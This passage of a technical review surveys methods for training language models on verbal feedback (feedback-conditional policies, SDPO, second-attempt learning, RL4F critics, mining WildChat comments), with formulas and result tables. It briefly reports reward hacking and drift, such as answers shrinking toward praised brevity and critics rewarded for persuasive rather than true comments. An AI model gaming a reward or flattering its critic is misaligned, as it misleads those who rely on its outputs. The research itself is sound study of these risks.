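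Suppose a model leads with the main finding in 20% of its summaries of drug trials. A critic writes "Clear, and starts with what matters" about 60% of those summaries and 5% of the others. Then 12% of all summaries lead with the finding and get this praise, and 4% get it without leading with the finding, so 75% of the praised summaries lead with the finding. A model trained on these summaries, each paired with its feedback, should therefore lead with the finding 75% of the time when the praise is in its prompt.

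In general, if π₀ is the original model, x the request, y the answer and u the feedback, the policy should learn

P(y | x, u) = π₀(y | x) · p(u | x, y) / Σ π₀(y′ | x) · p(u | x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. This is Bayes' rule again, but it infers which answer would explain the feedback, not which preferences would. As in ILF, the developers need only samples from p(u | x, y), not a formula for it. They generate answers with the original model, ask a critic for feedback on each, and train the model to reproduce the answer when the feedback precedes the request:

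maximise E[ log π_θ(y | x, u) ]

This step doesn't require sorting the feedback into good and bad, so a mixed comment such as "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" is as usable as pure praise.

Luo and colleagues prove that asking for praise u⁺ gives the same policy as maximising

E[ log p(u⁺ | x, y) ] − KL(π, π₀)

The method's implicit reward is therefore the log-probability that the critic would write the praise. If the critic tends to praise confident mistakes, a model trained on its feedback will produce them when conditioned on praise.

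The offline stage only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. In the online stage, a program puts praise from a stored pool in the prompt and has the model answer. The critic writes new feedback on the answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with this feedback instead of the praise. For example, if the prompt asks for "correct and clear" work and the model reaches a wrong conclusion, the model trains on that answer as an example of a wrong conclusion.

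The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano as the critic, which also gave each answer a score that served as the reward for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
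| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method ties with the best baseline in each column, since a lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean anything on tests like these. Matching GRPO is a respectable result for a method that never maximises a score. But the experiment used only one small model, and training on feedback brought no clear gain in accuracy over training on a score, even though feedback contains more information.

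Luo and colleagues say the method needs no verifier, no conversion to scalars and no data filtering, but they used a little of each to prepare the offline data. They discarded problems on which the model's eight attempts were all right or all wrong, chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the feedback for the pool of praise.

The model learned to act on the feedback in its prompt. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt contained strong praise and 17.1% when it contained feedback calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. The untrained model scored 63.8%. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74% of the answers contained code. The standard instruction-following version of the same model scored between 76% and 78% whatever feedback it was told to expect.

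This control also made training unstable, because some of the praise in the pool was for concise answers. The model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity, and trained on those answers, so its answers kept getting shorter. Removing feedback about length from the pool fixed this. Luo and colleagues' model got lower scores from GPT-5-nano than the GRPO model did at similar accuracy, which they take as a sign that their model avoided reward hacking. But the shrinking answers suggest that a model trained on verbal feedback can also drift towards whatever gets praised.

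### Re-scoring an attempt, token by token

A feedback-conditional policy needs feedback in its prompt even when in use. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to work without it. SDPO uses one model in two roles. As the student, the model attempts a problem. As the self-teacher, it receives the problem and the feedback, and calculates how probable each token of the student's attempt is given that feedback. The self-teacher generates no new text, so this step is much faster than generating a second answer.

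Training then brings the student's predictions closer to the self-teacher's at every position t:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), π_θ(· | x, u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The program treats the self-teacher's distribution as fixed when it computes the update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues show that this loss works like ordinary reinforcement learning with a different advantage. For a candidate token v at position t, it is

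Aₜ(v) = log [ π_θ(v | x, u, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_θ(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. SDPO assigns a separate advantage to every candidate token at every position, whereas GRPO assigns one to the whole attempt. In practice, the implementation computes advantages for the 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

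In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is asked for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so this code includes n, and `range(1, n)` would leave it out. The first token that has to change is the one after `return list(range(1, n`.

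The paper shows the result as shading, so the following probabilities are only an illustration.

| Token after `range(1, n` | Without the feedback | With the feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plus sign, as the model wrote | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |
| A closing bracket | 5% | 80% | +2.8 |

The update makes the plus sign less likely here and the bracket more likely, and it doesn't change tokens that are equally probable with and without the feedback. In the paper's run, most tokens also had values near zero, and the rest indicated how the range should change. If the only signal had been a failed test, GRPO would have applied the same negative value to the function's name, `return` and the mistaken plus sign.

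The comment needs interpretation because the letter n also appears in the function's name and as its argument, and it remains in the corrected line. A program that linked the comment to the letter, as the word lists in the object-collecting game would have done, would have attributed the error to the wrong tokens. The model interprets "n" as the last number in the list and identifies the characters that put it there.

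The example also raises the problem of scope. The original code does what the request literally asked for, so "Don't include n" may be one user's preference rather than a correction everyone would want. But the student trains on the request without the comment, so the next person who asks for all numbers from 1 to n may get a list one number short. The loss has no term like C3PO's to limit the change. In programming contests this doesn't matter, because the tests are the same for everyone.

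### What the gains in programming rest on

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. The feedback consisted of failed tests and error messages, such as one reporting a division by zero on line 73. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts.

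*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores come from the same 131 questions the model trained on. Training used a random half of each problem's tests and evaluation used all of them, so a program still had to pass tests that had never produced feedback. The comparison with GRPO is fair because GRPO was also evaluated on the questions it trained on, but we can't conclude much from the result about new problems.

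The self-teacher's prompt could also contain a correct program if one of the model's other attempts at the problem had succeeded. An experiment with shorter training runs separates the effect of the feedback from that of the correct program.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct programs | 42.6% |
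| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the model scored slightly below GRPO's final 41.2%, though GRPO had trained for longer. The large gain came from combining the messages with correct programs. Textual feedback therefore explains only part of the lead over GRPO, although the messages clearly added something the correct programs lacked. Adding the failed attempt made the results worse because it drew the self-teacher back towards the same approach.

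Hübotter and colleagues also tried giving every token in an attempt the same advantage, the average over that attempt. Accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's. The benefit therefore comes partly from having more information about the attempt as a whole and partly from identifying where it went wrong.

SDPO can work even when the only feedback is right or wrong, by giving the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same question. On four science subjects and a test of tool use, with two models, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Based on the scores for individual tasks, about 70% of the total gain came from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

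SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the model. On the programming problems, SDPO beat GRPO clearly with the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly with the smallest, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a mixture that gave GRPO's advantage 90% of the weight worked better than SDPO alone.

Because the self-teacher is the model being trained, its mistakes can compound. A self-teacher that followed every update reached a best accuracy of 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A self-teacher frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%, and two versions that changed slowly reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

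### Learning from second attempts

SDPO measures how likely the model's old answer is after the model reads the feedback, while Song and colleagues have the model write a new answer. In their first method, the model makes an attempt, receives a critique and tries again. They then train the model so that good second attempts become more likely when it sees the original problem without the critique. ILF's fine-tuning on refinements is similar, but Song and colleagues' method also learns from second attempts that fail.

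If x is the problem, y₁ the second attempt and R(y₁) its reward, the model's weights move in the direction

E[ (R(y₁) − b) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) ]

where b is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, so b is 0.25, and all four second attempts are correct. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75. If b were the average of the second attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing precisely when the critiques had worked best. A second attempt that fails has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. In tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, imitating only the correct second attempts worked less well.

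The update leaves out importance weights like those in ILF's derivation. Here the weight would be π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, u), which is a product over all tokens and so can become extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that including the weights made training unstable, even when they capped them, so they left them out and accepted some bias.

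### Learning to predict the critique

Their second method trains the model to write the critique itself. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, the model is given a problem and an attempt and learns to predict the critic's words, by minimising

−log π(u | x, y)

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to learning the missing likelihood. It estimates the probability of a critique given an output, but does not condition on w, the critic's preferences. It therefore models critics in general, or whichever critic supplied the data.

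Song and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why learning to predict criticism could improve an AI's first attempts. They argue that success is too rare a signal early in training. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the AI needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate even one direction in which to change. But every failure comes with a critique, and learning to predict it can develop internal features that the AI needs to solve the problem.

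Predicting critiques may help only when combined with a reward. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only on brief critiques from GPT-5-nano, its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Their model and critic differed from those in the other experiment, so the two results don't conflict.

Song and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The next table gives scores on first attempts, with no critique available. The last two rows are ratings from 1 to 10 by a language model, and the others are percentages of correct answers. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out who is lying. The mathematics rows show results from training on one of the two datasets that Song and colleagues used.

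| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
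| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. GRPO with two attempts also had access to the critiques, but on most tasks its first attempts were about as good as those of GRPO without them. A model can learn to use criticism when it has some and still make the same mistakes when it doesn't. Binary Matrix is an exception, where GRPO with two attempts scored 95.0% on its first attempts, compared with 12.5% for GRPO without critiques.

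Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked much less well. Some of the critics' value may still come from the larger model's knowledge of the problems, and the main comparison doesn't include a learner trained on the larger model's own solutions.

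The writing scores need more caution because a story has no correct answer to check it against. The learner trained on LitBench and scored about two points higher there than GRPO. The gain was 0.8 points or less on WritingBench, which has other kinds of writing and was judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Gains are normally smaller on unfamiliar tasks, but part of the LitBench gain may also have come from the learner adapting to the judge.

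In a later paper, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to behaviour that no program can check. They train a model to imitate people, for example in negotiations or as a character from a novel. A judge model criticises each attempt, and the model tries again with the criticism in its prompt. GRPO then puts first and second attempts in one group, so a second attempt gets a positive advantage only if it scores above the group's average. The method averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the original model, and it did better than GRPO on eight of the ten.

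### Whose feedback it was

All of this is often called learning from verbal feedback, but the texts had very different authors.

| Experiment | Text the model learned from | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Reviews of answers | GPT-5-nano |
| Hübotter and colleagues, programming | Error messages, failed tests, correct programs | A testing program and the learner itself |
| Hübotter and colleagues, science and tool use | Correct answers | The learner itself |
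| Song and colleagues | Critiques | Qwen3-235B |
| Sun and colleagues | Critiques and suggestions | A judge model |

The feedback in all of these results came from error messages or model judges rather than people. An error message always concerns the program that has just run, and it contains no exaggeration or hidden preferences. A model acting as a judge covers everything in its instructions, whereas a person leaves things out.

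Luo and colleagues use the feedback closest to how ordinary users write. They had GPT-5-nano write both professional-sounding reviews and casual remarks, such as one saying that the writer wasn't sure about the logic but had expected that number. Training on the casual remarks gave 32.8% in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for the reviews in the same set-up. The small loss is encouraging, but the model wrote both kinds in a single reply, so the casual remarks may reflect the same judgement as the reviews and differ mainly in tone. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would work for open-ended writing, where nothing can verify the result.

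### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

Other researchers soon ran SDPO and related methods on mathematics, often with bad results. Kim and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 problems, giving the self-teacher a correct solution to each. This training lowered one strong reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

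They trace the damage to the loss of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". A model working alone on hard problems used about 180 of these words per answer, and its answers ran to about 13,000 tokens. With the full solution in its prompt, it used about nine, in fewer than 2,000 tokens. A model that has the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it assigns these words a low probability, and SDPO trains the student to avoid them. But the student has no solution to consult, so it has to stop and reconsider to catch its mistakes.

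The advantage measures how much more likely a token becomes once the feedback is known, which information theorists call pointwise mutual information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation in mathematics, gives this as the leading explanation of the problem. A token that is useful to a model that hasn't seen the feedback can become less likely once the feedback is known, which makes its advantage negative.

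Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by penalising ten such words during GRPO training, without a self-teacher. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO, so using these words less is at least part of the cause of SDPO's drop in accuracy. SDPO's results also depended on the number of different problems. With 128 or fewer, it quickly reached high scores on the problems it trained on, with much shorter answers, but with 512 it began to fall behind GRPO. This would help explain the good results in chemistry, where all the questions were of six types, and on the 131 programming problems.

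Several other reports from 2026 describe instability:

- *STEPS* (2026) re-implemented SDPO for long mathematical reasoning with Qwen3-8B. Answers became much shorter and predictions less certain within 150 to 200 steps, and performance on held-back problems collapsed.
- *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied it to the version of Qwen3-8B without instruction training. The score dropped to zero within 20 steps, while the answers grew extremely long.
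- *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ran the same kind of training from two starting points. One model stayed stable and the other, which had already had extra training, collapsed. In the collapsing run, the uncertainty of the predictions and the size of the updates rose together, which may serve as an early warning.

A loss of variety is harder to notice. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its rarer solutions.

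Much of this evidence concerns self-teachers with full solutions in their prompts, and critiques may do less harm. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training on these critiques beat training on reference solutions by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1 points. The critiques changed the self-teacher's predictions mainly at the student's errors, while reference solutions changed them throughout the answer, even where the student was right.

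However, critiques of this kind are more like a corrected answer than a reader's comment. Other kinds of text can also cause problems. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), which trains models to be safe, the self-teacher received written principles instead of solutions, and plain self-distillation made the model's answers much shorter.

### What the model must already understand

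In SDPO, the student learns only from the difference between two sets of predictions by the same model. The advantages are all zero if the feedback doesn't change the predictions, and they train the student toward the wrong outputs if the model misunderstands the feedback. This explains why the gains grew with model size, and why the method would have been of little use for the programming model in the 2023 ILF experiment, which could rarely turn a critique into a working repair.

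This training can work even when the model can't yet solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on single, very hard programming problems. At first, the self-teacher produced no correct programs for most of these problems, even with the feedback in its prompt. On the nine hardest, repeated training on the feedback found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% when the model made the same number of attempts without training. The self-teacher only had to identify what was wrong with each attempt well enough to make the next one slightly better.

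A feedback-conditional policy and a model that learns to predict critiques can both start with less understanding of feedback, because they learn from examples which answers go with which comments. They still depend on earlier training when a comment uses words or raises points missing from the examples, as most comments from real readers would.

The methods also differ in what happens when the model misreads the feedback. Suppose it takes "Nobody cares how many hospitals took part" to mean that the reader dislikes figures. SDPO would then make every number in the summary less likely, including the 4,000 patients, and since its loss contains no reward, nothing in the training would correct the mistake. Song and colleagues' first method rewards the second attempt separately, so a misreading that leads to a worse answer earns a lower reward. This protection is strong for a logic puzzle, where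 a program can check the answer, but for a summary someone would first have to build a judge that can score it against what the reader meant.

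## Comments from real users and from model critics

Users often comment on a chatbot's answers without being asked. They write "No, I wanted a table" or "That's wrong" because they want a better answer. These messages cost nothing to collect, unlike the paid critiques used in ILF. But users have no instructions to be clear or fair, and some want the model to misbehave.

### How often users comment

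In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for user feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback.

| What the user does | Example | Instances |
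|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and says what to change | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

People don't always agree on which messages contain feedback. A second annotator labelled 100 of the conversations and agreed moderately well with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

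Estimates of how often users give feedback in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, differ widely. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages as negative (17%), positive (1%) or neither (82%). Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, and their figures imply that about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

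Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues used the five categories in the table, which count a request for missing detail as mildly negative. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as positive because it shows interest. A reader of the drug trial summary who asks, "What did it do to their hearts?" may be complaining about an omission or may want to know more. The two schemes would label that question differently and so train a model in opposite directions.

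### Finding the comments automatically

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, descriptions of the five categories and had it quote any feedback it found. On the hand-labelled conversations it returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of the real instances that it found, was 58%. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%.

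Mixtral never mistook praise for criticism or the reverse, and some of its apparent errors were debatable. For example, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, and the annotator labeled it a new question. But the model's confidence ratings were useless for filtering out mistakes, because it gave the highest rating to over 96% of the feedback it found.

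Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the model still reached only 61% precision and 36% recall on fully labelled conversations. Newer models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that most of the messages it labelled positive or negative really were.

### What training on the comments gained

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 comments from the whole collection, with about 15 critical comments for every positive one. They first trained three models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the largest model's answers after this training to its answers before it in 77 of 100 comparisons.

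Most of this gain had little to do with the praise. The original model had only learned to predict text, so almost any examples of a chatbot answering questions would have helped it. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on praised answers to the original model 78% of the time. When the researchers trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers instead, the figure was 75%. Two other automatic judges put the difference between praised and random answers at 4 and 6 points. Training on criticised answers as bad examples then added 1 to 4 points.

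This method reduces each comment to a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but later studies used the content of the comments. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO, the self-distillation method from the previous section, to real conversations, with the user's next message as the feedback. In one example, a user demands a yes or no on whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given this reply, the model assigns a lower probability to the unnecessary words, so training discourages them.

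They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the first score rose only to 50.7 and the second fell to 13.4. The changes are small, but they show that the method can learn something from comments that nobody wrote for training.

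The method can use raw data partly because irrelevant messages have little effect. If the user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the self-teacher's predictions for the email barely change, so the model barely changes either. A system that has to classify every message first lacks this protection when the classifier is wrong.

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, used the comments to rewrite answers, as ILF does, and then used DPO to train the model to prefer each rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a persona, a short summary of the user's likely preferences, inferred from past conversations. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewrites.

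In both of these studies, the model also wrote new answers without seeing the comment. The next table compares them with the answers it wrote after seeing the comment. For the 2024 study, the table uses random answers in place of those written without the comment. The scales differ between rows.

| Study and test | Without the comments | With the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues: preferred to the untrained model, judged by GPT-4 | 75% | 78% |
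| Jin and colleagues: preferred to ChatGPT's answer, judged with the user's history | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Jin and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The rows for Liu and colleagues show results from training on WildChat. When the training data came from LMSYS conversations instead, the comments again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but they slightly raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score and left Mistral's unchanged.

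### Why the results differ

The comments helped most when the test was specific to the user who made them. Jin and colleagues found a clear gain when the judge was given the user's history, but a gain of only about one point on Arena-Hard, which doesn't judge responses for a particular user. Someone who keeps asking for statistics probably wants them, but her requests are weak evidence that other users do.

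A test by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with answers GPT-4o-mini wrote without the comment. The reward model preferred the rewrite 48% of the time when it was given both the request and the comment, but only 19% of the time when it was given the request alone. A rewrite may satisfy a wish that the user expressed only in the comment, but training pairs it with the original request, so the model learns to add things that people haven't asked for. Guessing at unstated wishes may be useful on MT-Bench, where the questions are short, but Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess follows WildBench's long, detailed prompts less closely.

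The strength of the rewriting model also matters. GPT-4o-mini was much better than most of the models that wrote the original answers, so it would have avoided many of their faults without any comment. The comment then helps less, and following it can still make the answer worse.

Filtering made the largest difference. In an ablation by Jin and colleagues, training on unfiltered rewrites raised scores by 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on standard tests. With a quality filter, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Part of the filter discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original answer, so the success of learning from comments also depended on the reward model.

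Some of the noise may have come from the experiment itself. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer then followed a different answer, which might not have had the same fault.

### Vague, mistaken and contradictory comments

These studies give some direct evidence about imprecise speech, one of the two difficulties Casper and colleagues named in 2023. In the first table, only 18 of the 101 comments both pointed out an error and said what to change. The largest group of comments didn't mention the faulty answer at all, so a learner has to compare two versions of a request to work out what was wrong.

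A vague comment can still be useful if it locates the fault. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. After training on rewrites of the solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. People had already marked the faulty steps in this dataset, so the simulated users were more reliable than real ones. Jin and colleagues also report a comparison only with the model before training.

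Users also contradict one another. Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, and it classified 36% as wanting concise answers and 50% as wanting expansive ones. If a shared model trains on both "too long" and "tell me more", the updates partly cancel out. Giving the model a persona for each user reduces the conflict by identifying whose preference each comment expresses. It doesn't help when a single user contradicts herself, and Jin and colleagues list feedback that conflicts with the user's earlier requests among the main sources of noise.

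### Cultural differences

These studies contain little direct evidence on the other difficulty, cross-cultural differences in how people use language. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded non-English conversations from their evaluation because their annotators didn't know the languages, and Peng and colleagues used only English and Chinese. Neither study measures whether people from different cultures express the same opinion differently, or whether models misread them when they do.

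A "thank you" could be stronger evidence of a good answer from some users than from others. Suppose one group thanks a chatbot after 60% of good answers and 40% of poor ones, because its members consider it polite, while another does so after 10% of good answers and 1% of poor ones. If good and poor answers are equally common, an answer that gets a "thank you" has a 60% chance of being good in the first group and a 91% chance in the second. Both would count as praise under the categories used in these studies.

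Comments from more people seem to help. Jin and colleagues compared training data from 1,268 users with the same amount from 10 users, and the larger group's data produced a better model. Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models when they increased the number of users tenfold. But a reward model trained on a large group can still misinterpret people whose habits are unusual in that group. Researchers could test this with a version of the flight-booking game by assigning the same preferences to people from different cultures and checking whether a program infers those preferences equally well.

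### Training a critic by the revisions it causes

Human critics are scarce, so several groups have trained models to write critiques. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) judged a critic by whether its comments led to better answers. GPT-3 answers a question, and a critic less than 1/200 of its size comments on the answer. GPT-3 then revises the answer. A program scores the revision against a reference answer, and that score is the critic's reward. Only the critic learns, so the method works with a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain.

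One task was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. The reward for a list ŷ, when the correct list is y, was

R(ŷ, y) = 1 − (edits needed to turn ŷ into y) / (length of the longer list)

Suppose the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and GPT-3 leaves out "mug". The list needs one edit, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the critic writes "The word mug is missing" and GPT-3 adds it, the revision scores 1. The same comment would receive a lower score if GPT-3 put the word in the wrong place. Unlike a critic trained only to imitate existing critiques, this critic therefore learns which comments improve GPT-3's revisions.

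The researchers began with that kind of imitation, then continued training with the reward. They also tested story summaries and plans for everyday tasks, such as putting soap in a dishwasher. People wrote the reference critiques in the last row for the summaries and plans, and a program generated those for the word lists.

| Comment that GPT-3 received | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Plans (ROUGE-L) | Lists exactly right |
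|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | – | – | 63.7% |
| "Improve the answer." | 50.9 | 15.5 | 65.9% |
| From a critic trained only by imitation | 50.7 | 18.5 | 38.9% |
| From the RL4F critic | 52.6 | 21.3 | 66.1% |
| Reference critique | 55.8 | 39.1 | 75.9% |

RL4F outperformed a fixed prompt that asked the model to improve its answer. The margin was useful on plans, smaller on summaries and almost zero on lists. On plans, RL4F still did much worse than human critics.

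The imitation critic was trained on mistakes that a program inserted into lists, which weren't the mistakes GPT-3 tended to make. When GPT-3 followed the critic's bad comments, the share of correct lists dropped by 25 percentage points. Rewarding the critic when GPT-3's revisions were good eliminated this drop, because misleading comments then lowered the critic's score.

The reward doesn't depend on whether a comment is true. A false comment that prompted a better revision would be rewarded as much as a true one that did the same, and the critic could drift towards wording that influences GPT-3 but means little to a person. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of drift in the comments they sampled, but included no explicit safeguard against it. The method also needs reference answers, so the critic learns to move answers towards those references, even if a particular reader would have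 wanted something else.

### More critiques, and the mistakes critics share

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, produced critiques of 32,100 answers without human annotators. Most earlier critique datasets came from a single model, usually GPT-4, and any critic trained on them learned that model's mistakes. Lan and colleagues instead had four models criticise each answer. The models worked separately because in early trials they were easily swayed by one another's critiques. GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories, discarded or corrected the bad points, and merged the rest.

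They also used revisions to check the critiques, much as RL4F does. To compare two critiques, they had four small models revise the answer eight times each. They kept the pair for training only if the critique that GPT-4 rated higher also led to better revisions on average.

Their 7-billion-parameter critic scored 75.7% on CriticBench, a test of how well models criticise answers, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4 and an average of 55.6% for other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The score is an F1, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. These models are now old, so the result is better evidence that pooling critics helps than of how often current critics are wrong.

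Pooling works only if the critics make different mistakes. If five critics each miss 30% of errors independently, all five will miss the same error only 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, of the time. Now suppose that none of them can detect 20% of errors, and that each misses one in eight of the rest. Each critic still misses 30%, but together they miss about 20%, and adding more critics like them wouldn't help. In Lan and colleagues' system, GPT-4 is one of the four critics and also judges all four, so its mistakes can survive even when another critic contradicts them.

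Tayal and colleagues report the same pattern in their survey. Models become worse at correcting answers when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote them, particularly if the models are small. A critic also can't supply facts it lacks. Debates between similar models tend to end in agreement that adds nothing, and current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

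Errors shared by the policy and the critic do more harm in training than in a single conversation. If the policy invents a plausible side effect for the drug and the critic also treats it as real, the critique won't mention the error. The critique may praise the summary for its detail, and training will then make the invention more likely. Test results, search results and error messages can correct such errors because they don't depend on either model's judgment. But they are available only where something can check the answer, and Tayal and colleagues note that a model may still attribute an accurate error message to the wrong part of its work.

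### Wrong, flattering and malicious feedback

Some users complain when a model has done the right thing. Peng and colleagues found this when they trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat answers. They graded users' reactions from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction, left out neutral ones, and trained the model to estimate the probability that the grade y exceeds each level. The reward is the expected grade:

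R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

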